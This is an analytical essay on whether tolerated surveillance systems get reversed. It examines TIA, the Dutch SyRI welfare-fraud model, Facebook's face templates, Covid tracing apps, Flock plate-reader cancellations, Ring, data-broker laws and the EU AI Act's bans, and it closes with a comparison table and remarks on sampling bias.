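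The journalist Shane Harris later traced two of the most important parts of TIA to a research unit at NSA headquarters. *TIA Lives On* (Harris, 2006) reports that officials had renamed key projects and that funding continued, often under the same contracts. One of the two parts was the prototype that tied TIA's search tools together. It had included privacy-protection technology, which the new owners may have dropped or scaled back. If so, the campaign against TIA removed a safeguard and left the tools in place. Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On* replayed an exchange from a February 2006 hearing in which Senator Ron Wyden asked intelligence chiefs about the transfers. Michael Hayden, the former NSA director, asked to answer in closed session.

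Total Information Awareness (TIA) is weak evidence about whether a system can be undone once people are used to it, because it was a research project and people objected within months of hearing about it. Congress ended TIA in 2003, but the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme was still secret and continued. Congress later authorised that programme through Section 702.

### SyRI and the neighbourhood projects

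SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch system for finding people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. The government could combine files from the tax authority, benefit agencies, municipalities and others, and run them through a secret risk model. The law allowed 17 categories of data, so broad that the Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to think of any personal data that would not qualify.

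Civil society groups and a trade union federation sued the state and won on 5 February 2020. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to intrude on privacy, but held that the SyRI rules broke the European Convention on Human Rights because nobody outside the government could check how the model worked. They also feared it might pick people out for being poor or having an immigrant background.

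The judgment was narrower than its reputation suggests. The court left in force a more general section of the same law, which lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud. It also refused to order the government to destroy the data collected for SyRI, because it found the request too broadly worded.

Agencies then kept using the general section. Reporters found that the agencies had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods for data-driven checks. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* says that the warning signs included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare, and that the government had silently kept using a slightly adapted version of SyRI.

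The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment disputed this in a 2023 letter to parliament, *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik*. It said that under SyRI a computer merged everyone's files to look for suspicious patterns. In the neighbourhood projects, each agency drew up its own list of suspicious addresses, and officials met to discuss the ones that interested at least two agencies. The ministry called this human work, not an automated process. That is a real difference, but the ministry acknowledged in the same letter that the benefits authority had used the score from its childcare risk model to help choose addresses until July 2020. Until then, an algorithm had partly shaped the lists officials discussed.

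In May 2025 the ministry announced that it was ending the neighbourhood projects because the agencies involved no longer gave them enough support. The partnership behind them, which dates from 2003, was renamed because the old name had "wrong associations" (Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik* (2025)). It now plans joint projects organised by theme and is considering migrant workers as one of the themes.

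A new data-sharing law had taken effect two months earlier. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the law covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering and complex social problems. The trade magazine Computable reports that people will receive a notice when organisations exchange their data, which SyRI's rules did not require. Two parties to the SyRI case opposed the law nonetheless. The court's ruling seems to have improved the procedures without reducing the government's interest in combining files.

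### Facebook's face templates

Facebook introduced face recognition in 2010 to suggest whom to tag in photographs. In November 2021, when more than a third of its daily users had the feature switched on, the company announced that it would shut the feature down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. A template is a set of numbers describing a face, which software uses to recognise that face in other pictures.

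Of the well-known reversals, Facebook's 2021 shutdown of its face recognition system comes closest to a tolerated system being undone by objections, because people had used it for a decade and many liked it. Meta, Facebook's parent company, cited public concern and unclear regulation. It had also just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit in Illinois, where a 2008 law lets residents sue companies that collect their face data without consent. That law probably did more to end the system than any change in users' feelings.

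Meta kept the recognition software and the photographs, so it could make new face templates. In 2024 it began using face recognition again, to detect advertisements that misuse celebrities' pictures and to help people recover locked accounts. It says it deletes the face data after each comparison. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to let its smart glasses identify people, and quoted an internal document that suggested launching while civil society groups were busy with other concerns. If Meta does this, the glasses will be able to identify strangers in the street, whereas Facebook's users could at least turn recognition off for themselves.

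### The tracing system that ended

In April 2020 some three hundred scientists signed an open letter warning that "mission creep" could turn pandemic tracing apps into tools of mass surveillance. They preferred designs like the one Apple and Google had just announced, which worked as follows:

1. Each phone broadcast a random code over Bluetooth and changed it every few minutes.
2. Nearby phones stored the codes they received for two weeks.
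3. Someone who tested positive could choose to upload the codes their own phone had sent.
4. Other phones downloaded these codes and checked for a match themselves.

Apple and Google promised to switch off their Covid exposure notification system region by region once the emergency was over, and health authorities closed the apps that used it. England and Wales ended theirs in April 2023, Germany stopped sending warnings at about the same time, and American states followed around the end of the federal emergency that May. No police force appears to have gained a lasting tool from the system.

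Other pandemic systems did spread to new uses while they were running. Singapore's app let the government centrally retrieve records of whom users had been near. Ministers had said it was only for tracing infections, but in January 2021 they admitted that the police could also use the data and had already done so in a murder case. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan turned the health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which stopped them from travelling to protest. Most of the customers were trying to recover frozen savings. Both systems have since closed.

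Critics were therefore right about the risk but wrong about how long most of these systems would last. The comparison suggests that design matters more than public vigilance. Apple and Google's system was hard to misuse because the useful data was never collected in one place, and governments have little reason to keep a system that gives them nothing.

### Plate readers, town by town

The largest reversal under way is in the United States, where local governments are cancelling contracts for cameras that record passing cars. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing two cities over the cameras, counted 284 cancellations between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. More than 80 of those came after the beginning of September.

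Towns had approved these cameras for years with little argument, and in Texas many drivers paid for them without knowing. The Texas Tribune found that a state authority had helped install at least 3,200 Flock cameras using a $1 charge on car insurance. Legislators had unanimously approved the charge to fight catalytic converter theft, and told the newspaper that nobody had discussed spending it on cameras.

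The main change was that people learned more about the searches. Michigan Public reported that residents feared their town's data was helping federal agents deport people. TechSpot (2026) also cited reports that a Texas sheriff's office had searched for a woman who had obtained an abortion, and that federal agents had used the cameras to identify people at a gun show. Those two stories upset rather different voters. Americans usually mind surveillance less when their own party is in power, but here opposition has come from both sides. PBS's *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* reported that both candidates for governor of Pennsylvania had called for a ban. Sam Biddle, a reporter who covers surveillance, called the backlash "completely apolitical" in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026).

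Councils made many of the decisions, but sheriffs, mayors and police chiefs made others on their own. The police chief of Martinsville, Virginia, gave up because "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system". Other reasons included cost, a data breach and a false-arrest lawsuit. Some towns were responding to their state government more than to residents. Texas and Florida restricted the cameras within two weeks of each other (The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026)). After Texas paused state funding, Dallas announced it would cancel 321 cameras (Washington Examiner's *Dallas shuts down hundreds of Flock cameras after Abbott pauses funding* (2026)).

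Some places that drop Flock's license plate readers switch to another company's. Reno's council replaced Flock with an eight-year, $21.8 million deal with Axon, a police equipment company, that includes plate readers (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). Fairfield, Connecticut, took down every Flock camera and put up 54 readers from a rival (Rivers, 2026, *This Town Removed Every Flock Camera*). Cleveland's mayor proposed a switch to Axon in November (Lewis and Castele, 2026, *Cleveland looks to drop Flock, use Axon license plate readers*). The Institute for Justice excludes such switches from its count of 284 cases, so those cases are more complete reversals. They include Englewood, Colorado, which also rejected Axon, and El Paso, which shut down 150 cameras and barred officials from installing new ones without the council's approval.

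Cameras can also keep running after a city decides to remove them. According to the campaign group Ban the Cams' *Flock cameras remained active in two cities* (2025), Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended its contract after finding that Flock had installed new cameras and had not fully switched off the old ones. In Eugene, Oregon, the police auditor found cameras running weeks after the order to deactivate them. Some cities may start using the cameras again. Austin ended its contract in June 2025, but in May 2026 its mayor said that such technology could have helped police find three shooting suspects sooner, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

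Flock's customers share their images, so each departure makes the network less valuable to the rest, which helps Flock's opponents. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the tool had become "less useful" as its neighbours left. In the meantime, one place's cancellation does little to protect drivers if nearby places keep their cameras. The city of Newburgh, New York, ended its contract, but the neighbouring town of Newburgh still has cameras, and anyone who drives between the two passes them.

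Flock responded by cutting its standard retention period from 30 days to seven. ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* notes that the company will keep data longer when a search is tied to a case number, and that agencies can still set their own periods. New Hampshire law goes much further, requiring police to delete plate data within three minutes, according to the security site Breached.company (2026). Under that rule, police can still use a camera to spot a stolen car as it passes, but they can't use its data to look up where a particular driver was last month.

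### Ring and Flock

In 2025 Amazon's doorbell company Ring announced plans with Flock to let camera owners pass video to police through Flock's system. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Ring advertised a feature that searches a neighbourhood's cameras for a lost dog, and many viewers imagined it searching for people. The companies cancelled their partnership within days.

Ring did not give its Super Bowl advertisement as a reason for ending its partnership with Flock, and the dog-finding feature in the advertisement was unrelated to Flock, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon scraps partnership with surveillance company after Super Bowl ad backlash* (2026). Ring said the link had never gone live and no customer's video had reached Flock (Gioino, *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, 2026). News reports still often treated the end of the partnership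 as a victory for the public.

The partnership was therefore still a plan when the two companies dropped it, so there was nothing to undo. Ring kept the feature that had alarmed people. De Boer reported in *Ring Drops Police Surveillance Partnership* that Ring also kept its system for passing police requests to camera owners and its connection with Axon. Ring had made a similar retreat in January 2024, when it removed a tool that police used to ask residents for footage, but it brought the idea back through Axon in 2025.

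### Limits on selling data to agencies

State legislatures have begun to restrict the data trade. Montana limits data purchases by its own agencies, but it cannot bind federal agencies, so ICE may still buy the location history of someone in Montana.

Maryland and Oregon have banned companies from selling precise location data, which should reduce the supply for every buyer, including federal ones. The Massachusetts Senate passed a broad privacy bill that would keep personal data from federal authorities, and the House was considering similar legislation in February 2026, according to Epstein. Since 2026, California residents have been able to use a single form to ask every registered data broker to delete their data, and brokers must check for new requests regularly.

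These laws are too recent to show whether agencies are getting less data. A broker can also argue that a person consented, or that a reading isn't precise enough for the laws to cover. Still, legislators passed them after the trade had existed for well over a decade, which suggests that years of tolerance had not settled whether it should be allowed.

### Europe's bans and their exceptions

The EU's AI Act prohibits several uses of AI outright, and the first prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. They include:

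- scoring people on their behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits
- building face-recognition databases by copying faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
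- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with some exceptions for police
- using live face recognition and similar methods in public places for law enforcement.

The last ban has the widest exceptions. Police may use live recognition to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the act. A country must first pass a law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Searching recorded footage afterwards falls under looser rules. In 2025 Hungary allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned events, including Budapest Pride. Legal experts argued that this would break the act, but that depends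 partly on how soon after recording a search must happen to count as "live".

The EU's ban on scraping facial images to build recognition databases has not removed the databases that already exist. In 2024, before the ban took effect, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million under an older privacy law, the GDPR, for building one. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputed the regulator's authority over it.

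Later changes have left these prohibitions in force but delayed the requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include much of the biometric software that police may lawfully use. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to move the start date from August 2026 to December 2027. They also agreed to add a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

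Few of the EU AI Act's original bans ended a practice that was widespread in Europe. No EU country had a general social credit system, for instance. The act is better evidence that legislators can prevent a system from starting than that they can remove one that is already running.

### Who acted, and what happened to the records

| System | Who stopped it | What happened to the records | What followed |
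|---|---|---|---|
| Total Information Awareness | Congress, 2003 | Companies and agencies kept their own files | Tools moved to intelligence agencies |
| SyRI | A court, 2020 | The court refused to order their destruction | Neighbourhood checks, then a new data-sharing law |
| Facebook's face recognition | The company, after lawsuits, 2021 | Deleted the templates, kept the photographs | Narrower uses from 2024 |
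| Apple and Google's tracing system | Health authorities and the two companies, by 2023 | Codes expired on phones after two weeks | No direct successor |
| Plate-reader contracts | Councils, police and state governments, 2025–26 | Mostly expire unless police save them | Removal in many towns, rival cameras in others |
| Ring's link with Flock | The two companies, 2026 | None had passed between them | Ring kept its other police links |

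Protest did not formally end any of these systems, but it often persuaded the people with the power to end them. Campaigners against plate readers had an advantage over opponents of TIA and SyRI, because a town council is local and can cancel a contract in an evening. Courts and national legislatures have wider authority, but in the TIA and SyRI cases they stopped a named programme and left agencies with the power to do something similar. The expiry of Section 702 in June 2026 also had a limited effect, because surveillance orders already issued under it stayed in force.

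The fate of the records explains more about these cases than who acted to end each system. The tracing system ended cleanly because it had built no central file. TIA and SyRI were designed to search files that existed for other reasons, so those files remained available for later projects after the two ended. This supports a modest version of the preparation claim, in which stored data makes a system easy to revive, but someone still has to want to revive it.

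### Why famous reversals are a poor sample

These cases are well known because people fought over them, which biases the comparison. The comparison leaves out systems that nobody challenged, since a county that quietly renews its camera contract seldom makes the national news. This makes reversal look more common than it is. Journalists also look for programmes that survived under a new name and have less reason to cover systems that ended without a replacement, which makes reversals look less lasting than they are.

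Several of the cases also don't test whether people can undo a system they have tolerated. TIA never got past research, the tracing apps were emergency measures that many people declined to use, and Ring's link with Flock never started. Facebook's face recognition and the plate readers are better tests, because people had lived with both for years. Facebook's face recognition returned in a narrower form, and it is too early to judge what will happen with the plate readers.

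A fair test would be to list every surveillance system running in a given year, whether or not anyone had complained, and check what had become of each one ten years later. Nobody seems to have done this. Plate readers allow the closest approximation, because the cancellations can be compared with at least a rough total. Flock says that more than 5,000 communities use its products, about eighteen for each cancellation the Institute for Justice has recorded. In late summer 2026 the company also said that new city partnerships that year had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one, but it did not publish the figures, and dozens of towns have left since.
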